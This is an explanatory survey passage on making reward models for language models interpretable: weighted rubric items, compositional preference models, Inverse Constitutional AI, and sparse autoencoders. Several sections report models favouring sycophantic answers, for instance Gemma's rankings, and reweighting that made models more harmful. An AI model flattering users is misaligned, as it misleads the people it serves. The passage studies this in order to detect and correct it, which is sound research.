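Some design choices affect how the weights can be interpreted. Each item covers a single behaviour, and a higher mark always means more of it. Claude first wrote an item for political balance, but a balance score can't distinguish an answer that argues both sides well from one that argues neither. The researchers replaced it with one item for left-leaning arguments and another for right-leaning ones. For the same reason, excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback have separate items.

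For three items, the grader compares the answer with a second one from the same model. The first item is sycophancy, which a grader can't recognise from praise alone because the praise may be deserved. The grader rewrites the prompt without the user's opinion, gets a new answer, and scores how far the original judgement moved towards what the user wanted to hear. The second item covers movement in the opposite direction, and the third uses the same method to test whether a person's demographic group changes the answer.

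Most of the 329 items hardly vary within any given set of prompts. For example, an item about firmness is 0 whenever nobody argues. Gaebler and colleagues kept the items whose marks varied at least as much as those of a yes/no item that is "yes" 10% of the time, plus the items they planned to adjust, which left 89.

The annotators were also language models. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each received the full constitution and a set of candidate answers to a prompt, and picked the best one. The program removed that answer and asked again until it had a full ranking. Each model also did its own marking on the 89 items. The reward is again a weighted sum of marks, and the researchers fitted the weights with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. At every step, the probability of picking answer a is

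e^r(a) / (sum of e^r(b) over all answers b that are left)

If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the model picks the first with probability 0.67 and then the second with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of about 0.49. With only two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

The fit used 800 rankings for each model, on prompts about politics, harmful requests, feedback on users' work, and job recommendations. That is a small sample for estimating 89 weights. The weights also describe how one language model ranks answers when given the constitution, rather than human preferences or the constitution itself.

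### Changing the weights

Because the reward is a sum, a developer can change one part without changing the rest. Gaebler and colleagues did this and trained the three models on the result. For each of 1,000 prompts, a program picked the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set of candidates, and ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to write similar answers. The prompts, candidates and training settings were the same for all three models, so any difference between the trained models comes from the reward weights.

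For politics, the researchers added

(β/2) × σ × (mark for conservative arguments − mark for liberal arguments)

to the reward, where σ is the standard deviation of the original reward over the candidate answers. With β = 1, one extra level of conservative argument is worth half a standard deviation, and one extra level of liberal argument costs the same. They tried values from −3 to 3. They also tried "infinite" values, at which the political marks decide first and the other items only break ties.

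Another language model then judged whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each new answer better. Higher values of β moved all three models to the right. The shift also appeared in seven policy areas that the researchers had kept out of training, including abortion, guns and climate. The trained models covered a range comparable to that of existing commercial and open models, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of that range.

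To increase helpfulness, Gaebler and colleagues raised the weights of four items with harmless-sounding names, such as "treating the user as an intelligent adult". They used requests where people had judged the more helpful of two answers to be the less safe one. Helpfulness and harmfulness both rose, on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of harm. On these requests, an answer that does more of what the user asks is usually more harmful too, so raising these weights favours more harmful answers even if the weights of the harm items don't change.

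The two adjustments were largely independent. Changing the political weights left harmfulness fairly stable, but raising helpfulness made some of the most conservative models more liberal, especially Gemma. Scores on a general-knowledge test held up in all settings. On an instruction-following test, Gemma mostly scored above its untrained version and the other two below theirs.

The sycophancy results are probably the best argument for having readable weights. Gemma ranked answers with a constitution in its prompt that discourages sycophancy, but the sycophancy weight fitted to its rankings was positive, meaning it had favoured sycophantic answers. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. With an ordinary reward model, finding this would have required a special test. The researchers then lowered the reward for sycophancy and trained the models on the adjusted reward. To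 measure the effect, they had each model rate the same text for a user who said they liked it and for one who said they disliked it. The gap between the two ratings shrank in all three models, even for arguments, which were not in the training data. It didn't vanish, partly because the sycophancy marks are noisy.

Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version that forbids negative weights on desirable behaviours and positive weights on undesirable ones. It steered the models about as well as the unconstrained one, but it cannot reveal undesirable preferences. An auditor would need the unconstrained fit to learn that Gemma's rankings favour sycophancy.

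### Agreement with neural reward models

The researchers checked whether the fitted weights give sensible rankings by comparing those rankings with the ones from five neural reward models, some older and some recent leaders. On the prompts about harmful requests, the rankings from Gemma's and Qwen's marks agreed with the neural models about as well as the neural models agreed with one another. The version with sign restrictions behaved almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.91. With GPT-OSS, the unrestricted weights had correlations of only 0.35 to 0.45 with the neural models.

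Agreement was lower on the feedback, politics and job prompts, where it was generally below the agreement among the recent neural models. So agreement was close for only two of the three base models, on one of the four kinds of prompt.

It is unclear how much the limited agreement with the five neural models counts against the method. The neural models learned largely from general preference data and the 89 weights from rankings under a constitution, so they should differ wherever the constitution departs from ordinary preferences. Gaebler and colleagues point out that closer agreement could simply mean sharing a fault such as sycophancy. The comparison also doesn't measure fidelity, because the weights don't describe any of the five neural models. A developer who wants to explain a reward model could fit the 89 weights to that model's own scores, then test how well they predict its scores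 on new answers.

### What a weight means when features overlap

A weight gives the effect of its feature with all the others held fixed, which is not the same as the feature's overall importance. Suppose the three-feature model from the example gets a fourth feature, "depth", and the scorer always gives it the same mark as detail. Weights of 0.5 for detail and 0 for depth now predict the same choices as 0.25 and 0.25, or as 1.5 and −1. With the last set, a reader would conclude that annotators dislike depth. A penalty on large weights leads the fit to one of these solutions, but the annotators' choices don't favor that solution over the others.

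Real features overlap only partly, but Go and colleagues found that most of theirs are positively correlated. Their Flan-T5-XL model has a weight of −0.120 for readability and +0.124 for ease of understanding. The two scores probably measure nearly the same thing, so the weights almost cancel out. Annotators probably don't prefer answers that are easy to understand but hard to read. The model also rewards both longer answers (0.075) and answers that the scorer considers not too long (0.081). These weights are consistent with each other, but either one alone is easy to misread.

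Overlap between features also limits what developers can achieve by changing a weight. The reward changes as intended, but developers train on whole answers, and an answer with more of one feature usually has more of the features that overlap with it. For this reason, putting extra weight on four helpfulness items led to more harmful models.

The same difficulty affects models that combine named features with a neural network. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added four features to neural reward models for HH-RLHF: length, toxicity, signs of refusal, and similarity between prompt and answer. They report that ranking quality, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. But the network reads the same text and can learn the effect of length or refusal by itself, in which case the weight on a named feature reflects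 only the part of its effect that the network didn't capture.

### When the scorer is opaque

The name of a feature comes from a prompt, while the marks come from a language model that nobody can read. Go and colleagues' two scorers used the same prompts on the same dataset, and some of the fitted weights differ a lot:

| Feature | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
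| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Considers the asker's context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |

The annotators' choices are the same in both columns, so the differences come from the scorers and from how their marks overlap. Go and colleagues describe the order of the weights as generally consistent apart from a few features. Detail and factuality are important in both columns, but over all 14 features the rank correlation between the two orders is only about 0.27. It is therefore reasonable to conclude from this model that annotators care about detail and factual accuracy, but not that they care about relevance.

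Even a stable weight applies to a feature's score, which may not match the quality the feature is named after. In one of Go and colleagues' examples, an answer attributes the Mona Lisa to a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century, yet GPT-3.5 gave it a factuality score above the training-data average. The weight of 0.187 on factuality is therefore a weight on how factual GPT-3.5 rates an answer. Current models would catch this mistake, but a similar problem will remain wherever the scorer is unreliable.

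A feature's name can also suggest the opposite of what a high score means. The feature "biased" has a positive weight in both models, but the prompt defines a score of 10 as "not biased at all", so the weight favors less biased responses. The table above gives "fail-to-consider-context" a positive name for the same reason.

When Go and colleagues rewrote all the prompts with GPT-3.5, the win rate with Flan-T5-XL went from 74.2% to 71.7%, a difference within the margin of error. This shows that the model as a whole does not depend on exact wording. Individual weights might still change, since weight could easily move from one overlapping feature to another without changing the total.

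Like a broad rule, a broad feature such as "helpfulness" explains little, so a reward model with one weight on helpfulness is about as opaque as a neural one. Gaebler and colleagues' narrow items with written scales are easier to check, because a person can compare an answer with the scale and dispute the score. The scores still depend on the grader, and the positive sycophancy weight appeared in only one of three models.

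### When something important has no feature

If annotators care about a quality that isn't on the feature list, the fit assigns its effect to correlated features that are, much as a neural reward model can reward length in place of accuracy. For example, if annotators like warm answers, which tend to be more detailed, and warmth has no feature, detail gets the weight. The weights don't reveal the problem, and low accuracy is ambiguous because noisy labels also cause it. If adding features raises accuracy, as it did on SHP when Bravansky and colleagues went from 14 automatic features to 50, the shorter list was missing something useful. But a plateau shows only that the program proposing features has run out of useful ones.

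Designers can also leave a feature out deliberately. Gaebler and colleagues' rubric has an item for whether a response treats people differently by demographic group, but none for which group benefits. They built preference pairs in which a language model recommends one of two jobs to a person with a male or female name, then flipped a growing share of the labels to favour the job stereotypical for that gender. As the share grew, language models trained with neural reward models made more stereotypical job recommendations, and their film recommendations became more stereotypical too. With the rubric-based reward, the recommendations hardly changed, even when every label favoured the stereotype.

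The comparison was somewhat unequal, because the researchers fine-tuned the neural reward models on 400 hiring pairs alone, while the rubric weights also had to fit 600 unaltered rankings on other subjects. The explanation is still convincing, since a weighted sum of marks can't reward a difference that doesn't affect any of the marks. But for the same reason, the rubric couldn't learn a preference that developers want to keep if nobody had written an item for it. The rubric is also a poor tool for discovering this kind of bias. Someone reading weights fitted to entirely stereotyped labels would find no rule about gender stereotypes, even though such a rule would predict every hiring label.

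## Inferring a constitution from preference pairs, 2024–2025

A compositional preference model can weight only the features that a person or program listed before the fit. Inverse Constitutional AI instead derives rules from the annotators' choices. A language model reads a pair and proposes rules that might explain the choice, and a program keeps the rules that match the most choices across the data.

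The name refers to Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers write a constitution, a language model uses it to criticise and compare answers, and the assistant learns from this feedback, which replaces many human choices between answers.

Findeis and colleagues posed the reverse problem. Given a set of choices, they look for the constitution c that maximises

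agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

Here p_o is the list of the annotators' choices, and p_M(c) is the list of choices that a judge model M makes on the same pairs when its prompt contains the constitution c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two lists match. The best constitution depends on M, because each constitution is scored by the choices M makes with it.

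### The five steps

1. **Generate.** A language model sees the chosen and the rejected answer and proposes rules of at most ten words, each beginning "Select the response that". It does this with two prompts. One of them presents the choice as a search for bad answers, so that the model also proposes unflattering rules.
2. **Cluster.** An embedding model turns every proposed principle into a vector, and a standard algorithm groups vectors that lie close together. This collects near-duplicates.
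3. **Subsample.** The program keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. **Test.** The judge model sees a pair together with several principles and gives a separate verdict for each: first answer, second answer, or not relevant. The program compares these verdicts with the annotators' choices.
5. **Filter.** The program drops principles that are wrong more often than right, and those relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones, and keeps the top n.

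Suppose there are 100 pairs. A broad principle applies to 80 of them. It is right on 48 and wrong on 32, so its score is 16. A narrower one applies to 15 and is right on 14, for a score of 13. The broad principle ranks higher although it is right on only 60% of the pairs it applies to. A third principle is right on all eight pairs it applies to, but the program drops it for low coverage.

The finished list has no weights. The judge model receives it along with a new pair and instructions to follow the principles that apply, or to pick at random if none does. The instructions don't cover conflicts between principles.

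### Rules planted in the data

For a first test, Findeis and colleagues made three artificial datasets of 30 pairs each, with ten pairs for each of three known rules. In the first, the rules were matters of taste on which a language model should have no strong view, such as "prefer cats over dogs". In the second, the preferred answers were truthful, helpful and polite, and the third had the same pairs with every label reversed. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, and the figures are averages over six runs.

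| Dataset | Judge without a constitution | Judge with the extracted constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | 100% | 92.2% |
| The same, reversed | 0% | 84.4% |

The researchers extracted and tested each constitution on the same 30 pairs, so the table shows that the method can describe a dataset but not that the rules carry over to new pairs. On artificial data with three true rules, agreement rose with the number of principles, from 52% with one to 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. The researchers used five principles in most of the later experiments.

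The method probably recovered a preference that the paper describes incorrectly. The paper lists "prefer green over blue" among the arbitrary tastes, but the best extracted constitution recommends blue and still reproduced 96.7% of the labels. That would hardly be possible if a third of the labels favoured green, so they probably favoured blue.

### Original and flipped labels

The next test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each labelled by four people. In every run, the researchers took the majority choice, extracted a constitution from 65 random pairs and tested it on another 65. They then repeated the procedure with every label flipped, so that the "chosen" answer was the one most people had rejected. GPT-4o wrote the constitutions, and both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo applied them. The researchers later reran the flipped version with 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing.

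| Labels | Judge | Without a constitution | With a constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 65 pairs | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| Original, 65 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| Flipped, 65 pairs | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Flipped, 65 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% |
| Flipped, 324 pairs | GPT-4o | 33.8% | 61.5% |
| Flipped, 324 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45.8% | 54.2% |

With the original labels, the five-principle constitution slightly lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators, from 72.6% of pairs with no principles to 68.5%. The 68.5% is therefore not the share of choices that the principles explain. GPT-4o's developers had trained it on similar human preferences.

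A rough calculation shows why the flipped labels are more informative. Suppose a constitution decides 40% of pairs and is right on 70% of those, while the judge decides the other 60% by its default preferences, which match the original labels 73% of the time. Agreement is then 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 73%, or about 72%. The judge alone would reach 73%, so the principles appear worthless. The judge's default preferences match only 27% of the flipped labels, so an equally good constitution for those labels gives an agreement of 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 27%, or about 44%. This is 17 points above the judge alone, and the gain can only come from the constitution's text.

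By this standard, GPT-4o's rise from 27% to 66% is strong evidence that the constitutions carry information about the labels. The researchers also fine-tuned PairRM, a 400-million-parameter reward model, on the same small training sets, but it reached only 38.5% on the flipped labels because a few dozen pairs could not undo its earlier training.

But the judge's own preferences also affect the flipped test. Flipping GPT-4o's verdicts without a constitution gives 72.3% agreement, which is higher than with the extracted principles. A one-line constitution, "select the worse answer", might do nearly as well. Some of the extracted principles came close to this, favouring nonsensical logic or a lack of detail. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few such rules are enough to put the model into an "opposite persona" that reverses its usual choices even on pairs the rules don't cover. If so, some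 of the 66% comes from GPT-4o reversing what it already knows about people's preferences.

Agreement depends heavily on the judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo received the same GPT-4o-written constitutions and reached 39.5% on the flipped labels, 27 points below GPT-4o and worse than a coin flip. With the constitution that did best on the flipped training pairs, GPT-4o reached 70.0%, Claude 3 Opus 58.9% and Claude 3 Haiku 59.7%. The two Claude models had scored 24.2% and 36.9% without it, so the constitution also works for models from another company, though they score about ten points lower than GPT-4o. An agreement figure therefore measures the text and the judge together, and it means little without the judge's score on the same pairs with no constitution.

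### Single users and groups

Short lists of principles might also describe what one person likes. Findeis and colleagues picked two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models, because the users' tastes seemed to differ. One had made 12 choices and the other nine. The researchers generated a constitution of three principles for each user and strengthened the prompt's instruction that GPT-4o not follow its own opinion.

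The first user's constitution raised agreement with that user from 83.3% to 93.1%, and the second user's raised it from 88.9% to 94.4%. Each constitution did worse on the other user's choices. The gains are only about one extra choice in 12 and half a choice in nine, and the researchers again had no separate test pairs. Some principles concern the subject of one conversation, such as the timeline of the Beatles or the wordplay in a joke, and would rarely apply to the user's other questions.

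The experiment with groups had more data, which came from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics with 1,396 annotators from many countries. Its creators had found that people born in one region rated Mistral-7b unusually high and those born in another rated Llama-2-7b unusually low, but had not explained why. Findeis and colleagues took 30 pairs in which the first group preferred Mistral-7b and 80 in which the second rejected Llama-2-7b.

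| Choices by | No constitution | First group's constitution | Second group's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (30 pairs) | 58.3% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| Second group (80 pairs) | 57.1% | 37.9% | 61.5% |

The first group's constitutions repeatedly include principles favoring concise answers without unrelated information, while the second group's often include ones favoring more detail. These preferences could plausibly explain the ratings, but the way the pairs were picked allows another explanation. Mistral-7b wrote the chosen answer in all 30 of the first group's pairs, so "Prefer the concise answer" may describe how Mistral-7b writes more than what the group likes. Pairs in which the same people rejected Mistral-7b's answer would help separate the two explanations.

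### A table of suspected biases

The principles can also be tested as hypotheses on a larger dataset, without being combined into a constitution. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidates from 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena, and selected by hand those that looked like undesirable biases. GPT-4o-mini then applied each one to 13,253 pairs from three datasets. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then coverage.

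| Select the response that… | AlpacaEval (648 pairs) | Chatbot Arena (5,115) | PRISM (7,490) |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | 52.2% / 80.4% | 57.1% / 97.1% | 57.7% / 96.9% |
| has a numbered list | 73.4% / 12.2% | 62.3% / 45.5% | 71.6% / 17.7% |
| takes a definitive position, ignoring nuance | 58.6% / 10.8% | 57.1% / 11.4% | 49.1% / 31.2% |
| puts neutrality before information | 50.0% / 2.2% | 40.8% / 10.2% | 58.0% / 46.2% |
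| is too vague and general | 30.4% / 15.7% | 26.8% / 9.6% | 26.1% / 23.1% |

A principle with an accuracy well below 50% is as informative as one well above it, because it can be reversed. In two of the datasets, annotators chose the vaguer answer only about a quarter of the time, so "avoid the vague answer" would be right on roughly three quarters of the pairs it covers. PRISM's annotators tended to favour neutral answers and Chatbot Arena's tended to reject them, so a single rule about neutrality for "human preferences" in general would be wrong for one of the two datasets.

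The figure for AlpacaEval's neutrality rule rests on only 14 pairs. The researchers point out that the preference for a definitive stance may be a reaction against assistants that hedge too much rather than a liking for overconfidence. They found no direct evidence of biases about gender or minorities, but they warn that the method could miss them, because such biases affect few pairs and the method favours rules with broad coverage.

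### Testing matters more than proposing

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to see which were necessary. The table shows agreement averaged over six runs, with GPT-3.5-Turbo on the artificial data and GPT-4o on AlpacaEval.

| Version | Arbitrary tastes | Truthful, helpful, polite | The same, reversed | AlpacaEval, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.7% | 92.2% | 84.4% | 66.4% |
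| One prompt for proposing principles | 82.2% | 89.4% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Five pairs in each prompt | 83.3% | 98.3% | 69.4% | 72.1% |
| Duplicates kept | 80.0% | 93.9% | 83.9% | 70.0% |
| No testing or filtering | 51.7% | 69.4% | 31.1% | 40.8% |

Leaving out the fourth and fifth steps does by far the most harm. A language model can always produce a reason for a choice, but many of these reasons are apparently wrong or apply only to the pair they came from. Counting how often each reason gives the right or wrong verdict on the other pairs shows which ones are useful as rules.

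The other changes have mixed effects. Results for single versions vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 31 points, so most of the smaller differences may be noise. Keeping duplicates helped on the flipped AlpacaEval labels, perhaps because repeating a rule made GPT-4o more likely to judge against its default preferences. This is another sign that the constitution works partly by steering the judge. The repetition also makes the constitution a worse description for a human reader.

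### Several constitutions for the same choices

Suppose the longer answer is also the more detailed one in all 100 pairs of a dataset, and annotators chose it 65 times. "Prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the more detailed answer" then both have 100% coverage and 65% accuracy, so the testing step can't distinguish them. If the clustering step groups them together, the program keeps one at random, and the published constitution may name length after one run and detail after the next.

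The choice between the two rules matters when the constitution is applied to a new pair with a padded 400-word answer and a dense 150-word one, because the rules then lead to different choices.

Only pairs where the rules disagree can distinguish between them, and a dataset may have few of these. Suppose the longer answer is the less detailed one in ten of the 100 pairs, and annotators prefer the more detailed answer in seven of those. The rule about detail is then ahead by four percentage points, but annotators choosing at random would prefer the more detailed answer in seven or more of the ten pairs about one time in six. At the same rate of disagreement, a sample of 65 pairs, like the ones from AlpacaEval, would have only six or seven such pairs.

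Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that different constitutions can explain the same preferences about equally well, a problem statisticians call the Rashomon effect. In their results on the original AlpacaEval labels, only three of the six constitutions contain a principle favouring verbose or redundant answers. The best of the six begins with "Select the response that includes redundant information", while the worst asks for a neutral and informative tone.

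Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) report a starker case in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They ran the algorithm on PRISM twice, once with DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and once with GPT-4o-mini, and the resulting constitutions reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of the test choices. The DeepSeek principles concern feelings, relationships and staying in character, while the topics of the GPT-4o-mini principles include inviting the user to say more, cleaning steps and cash flow. The researchers picked these two runs because their scores were so close, so the example shows that very different constitutions can score alike, but not how often this happens.

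A principle can fit the choices without having played any part in making them. Findeis and colleagues state that their method shows only correlation, and their software prints a warning about this with every constitution it generates. They are particularly concerned that someone could pick, from several constitutions that fit a group's choices well, the one that supports a prejudice about that group. Showing that a quality affects a choice requires changing that quality and seeing whether the choice changes, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did by rewriting answers.

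Still, an undesirable principle that fits the data deserves attention even if annotators did not have it in mind. A reward model trained on the same pairs may learn the same rule, which is much harder to find among millions of weights.

Their other main warning is that a constitution is a "lossy" compression. Five short rules can't represent every consideration behind the choices, and some choices can't be recovered from any short list. They suggest that developers who care most about accuracy may do better with an ordinary reward model.

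### Other methods from 2024

Kostolansky developed the same idea at about the same time in his MIT master's thesis of May 2024, also titled *Inverse Constitutional AI*. He reversed the order of the early steps, first grouping the preference pairs and then asking a language model for principles that explain each group. He concluded that this approach failed because the groups reflected the topics of the conversations rather than the preferences. For example, two pairs about cooking have similar text even if the annotator wanted brevity in one and detail in the other.

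According to Findeis and colleagues, Kostolansky and Manyika also developed an iterative version. It starts from an initial constitution and improves each principle based on how much that principle raises the probability a model assigns to the annotator's choice. Probabilities are less noisy than sampled verdicts, but some companies don't reveal them for their models. The experiments also used a fairly weak model, Llama-2-7b.

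*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) aims to describe how two language models differ. It treats each difference as a "vibe", a scale with two ends, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads small batches of answers from both models and proposes the scales. Two judge models then decide which answer in each pair is further towards the "high" end. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie.

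A vibe is kept only if the judges agree with each other reasonably well and one model scores higher than the other often enough. The program then prompts GPT-4o for new vibes, using the pairs where the vibes found so far fail to identify which model wrote which answer. Finally, logistic regression predicts the users' choices from the vibes, much as in a compositional preference model.

On Chatbot Arena conversations, the vibes identified which model wrote an answer with 80% accuracy but predicted the user's choice with only 61%. A likely reason is that no step removes vibes that distinguish the models but don't matter to users. Dunlap and colleagues assume at the filtering stage that the proposed vibes already matter to users, because the prompt asks for useful ones.

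They also compared the vibes with the results of an earlier study that asked 200 annotators how ChatGPT's answers differ from human ones. The vibes covered most of the study's ten findings, but not that ChatGPT may fabricate facts or that it sticks to the literal question while people pick up on hidden meanings. Dunlap and colleagues think GPT-4o failed to propose these because they are weaknesses of GPT models. Inverse Constitutional AI could have the same problem, since its testing step can only keep rules that a language model has proposed.

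### Improved versions of the algorithm

In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) found that the original algorithm often produced principles too closely tied to one conversation. One such principle was to select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Later steps can discard such a principle but can't repair it, and because the algorithm draws one principle from each group at random, it may keep the hot-sauce principle and lose a better one.

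Their first version asks for more general principles and takes the one nearest the centre of each group. Their second version also represents each pair by the difference between the two answers' vectors, computed separately for content, style and sentiment. It groups similar differences and shows the language model three pairs from the same group at once. This should partly avoid Kostolansky's problem, because subtracting one answer's vector from the other's removes much of the topic they share.

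They tested both versions on three datasets. In the first, GPT-4o had rewritten answers to follow one of five known principles (50 test pairs). The second came from UltraFeedback and included only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points out of five (500 test pairs). The third was an unfiltered sample of the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF (500 test pairs). As a control, they gave the judge an unrelated constitution with rules such as preferring cats to dogs.

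| Constitution | Known principles | Clear differences | Unfiltered choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 62.5% | 47.0% | 56.6% |
| Original algorithm | 92.0% | 71.2% | 60.7% |
| First improved version | 94.0% | 73.8% | 60.6% |
| Second improved version | 93.0% | 76.2% | 60.8% |

The changes helped only where the differences between answers were clear. On the known principles, a two-point difference is a single pair. On the unfiltered choices, all three algorithms score about the same, only four points above a control that used rules about cats and dogs. Most of the gap between 50% and 60% therefore comes from the judge, which makes 60% weaker evidence that the constitution describes the annotators than it would seem without the control. Henneking and Beger suggest that the judge resists picking harmful answers regardless of its instructions.

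Adding UltraFeedback's numerical ratings to the first version's prompt raised agreement from 73.8% to 76.8%, so ratings that show how much better an answer is seem to help a model infer why it was preferred.

They also placed a constitution directly in the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The resulting answers won 46.7% of comparisons against the same model's answers without the constitution, with a standard error of about five points. This provides no evidence that a list of principles in the prompt can replace training on the pairs.

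### Measuring a fixed list of traits

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), by part of the original team, uses the testing step on its own. For each trait on a list, such as "is more verbose" or "makes more confident statements", a judge model marks which answer in a pair shows it more. People compiled the standard list from earlier research and online discussion, but the software can also generate one with Inverse Constitutional AI. Comparing the marks with the annotators' choices shows which traits the data favour, and comparing them with the source of each answer shows which traits a model has.

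The main measure is called strength, and it multiplies coverage by Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance:

strength = κ × coverage, where κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The software shuffles the order of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.5 and κ is twice the accuracy minus 1. Strength therefore equals the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total number of pairs. This is the score that ranked principles in the original algorithm, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. For the rule about overly lengthy answers on PRISM, the figures in the earlier table give a strength of 0.969 × (2 × 0.577 − 1), or about 0.15.

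On general Chatbot Arena data, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the most encouraged traits were more structured formatting (0.17) and greater verbosity (0.16), followed by factual correctness (0.11), more examples (0.10) and more confident statements (0.10). The most discouraged traits were conciseness (−0.09) and an avoidant tone (−0.07).

The greater strength of formatting principles does not show that users care more about formatting than about facts. Strength depends on coverage, and two answers may differ in layout far more often than in correctness. The judge can also count only the factual errors it detects, and these are harder to detect than formatting such as bulleted lists.

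The software can also compare groups of annotators on the same pairs. In the MultiPref dataset, verbosity had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of expert annotators, 0.37 for both sets of non-experts, and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. Developers who replace experts with an AI annotator would probably get data that favour long answers somewhat more. The researchers call traits with positive strength "encouraged", but say this means only that the traits are correlated with annotators' preferences, since annotators may not have intended to reward them.

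### A list of principles is not yet a decision rule

Clifford and colleagues, including Findeis, later measured how much of the result comes from the model that applies the constitution. They kept the principles and the judge's verdict on each one fixed, and varied how the verdicts combine into a choice. In the original method, a language model reads the constitution and decides. They compared this with four methods that can be inspected: a majority vote, a priority rule that follows the most accurate principle that applies, a decision tree, and boosted trees. The experiments covered three datasets and six language models, with 30 principles in each constitution.

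They also tested a refined algorithm, ICAI+, which drops weak principles after a small trial. For principles of middling accuracy, it gives the language model examples where each principle succeeds and fails, then prompts it to rewrite them. The rewritten principles tend to contain exceptions, such as preferring specific details unless the user asks for brevity. The table shows accuracy on test pairs, with margins of error of two to three points.

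| How the verdicts combine | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the constitution | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Boosted trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Priority rule | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote picked the same answer on only 73.4% of pairs. With the refined principles, they agreed on 78.4%, and the gap in their accuracy almost closed. If the principles are good enough, a developer can therefore use a simple vote that anyone can check and lose little accuracy.

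The single tree does worst because it tests one principle at a time, so it needs a very large number of branches to count a majority vote. A majority vote is an M-of-N rule, the kind Towell and Shavlik studied. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree computing an exact majority of d principles, for odd d, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves, which is 16,384 for 29 principles.

In one of their runs, the written list may have contributed little. DeepSeek's 30 principles for AlpacaEval had an average accuracy of 88% on the training pairs, but the median principle applied to only about two of the 520 pairs. On the test pairs, average accuracy fell to 59%, and at least half of the principles applied to no pairs. The language model that read this constitution still matched 68.0% of the test choices, compared with 61.7% for the majority vote. Most of its success must have come from its own judgment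 of answer quality. The original method's 10% coverage threshold would have removed most of these principles.

Models don't apply even a single principle consistently. Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply the same 60 principles to the same pairs. Two models agreed on whether a principle was relevant 82.8% of the time. When both found it relevant, they picked the same answer 72.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A model asked twice gave the same answer 80.5% of the time, so about 70% of the disagreement between models may be noise within a single model, and the rest probably reflects different readings of the words. Refinement raised agreement between models only to 73.0%. Clifford and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes an extracted constitution also name the models that proposed, tested and applied it.

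## Finding named features in preference data and reward models, 2024–2026

Inverse Constitutional AI can only keep rules that a language model has proposed, and a compositional preference model can only weight features that someone has listed. In 2024 researchers began to look for candidate features in the vectors that language models use to represent text. A small network called a sparse autoencoder splits each vector into a few parts, and a person or a language model then tries to name the parts.

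### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents a text as a vector of up to several thousand numbers. A single number in it rarely means anything, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

z = TopK(W(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

W measures how strongly each feature in the dictionary is present in x, and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets the others to 0. The columns of D are the features' directions, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. Training adjusts W, D and b to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂. Instead of using TopK, some versions set negative strengths to 0 and add a penalty on the total strength, which also leaves few features active.

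Suppose x has only two numbers, b is 0, K is 1, and the dictionary has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). W uses the same directions as D.

| Input x | Strengths before TopK | What TopK keeps | Rebuilt vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2, 0, 1.2 | feature 1 at 2 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | feature 3 at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| (3, 3) | 3, 3, 4.2 | feature 3 at 4.2 | (2.52, 3.36) | 0.36 |

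Without the third feature, the autoencoder could only rebuild (3, 4) as (0, 4), with a squared error of 9. Training therefore adds a direction like (0.6, 0.8) to the dictionary if many texts lie along it.

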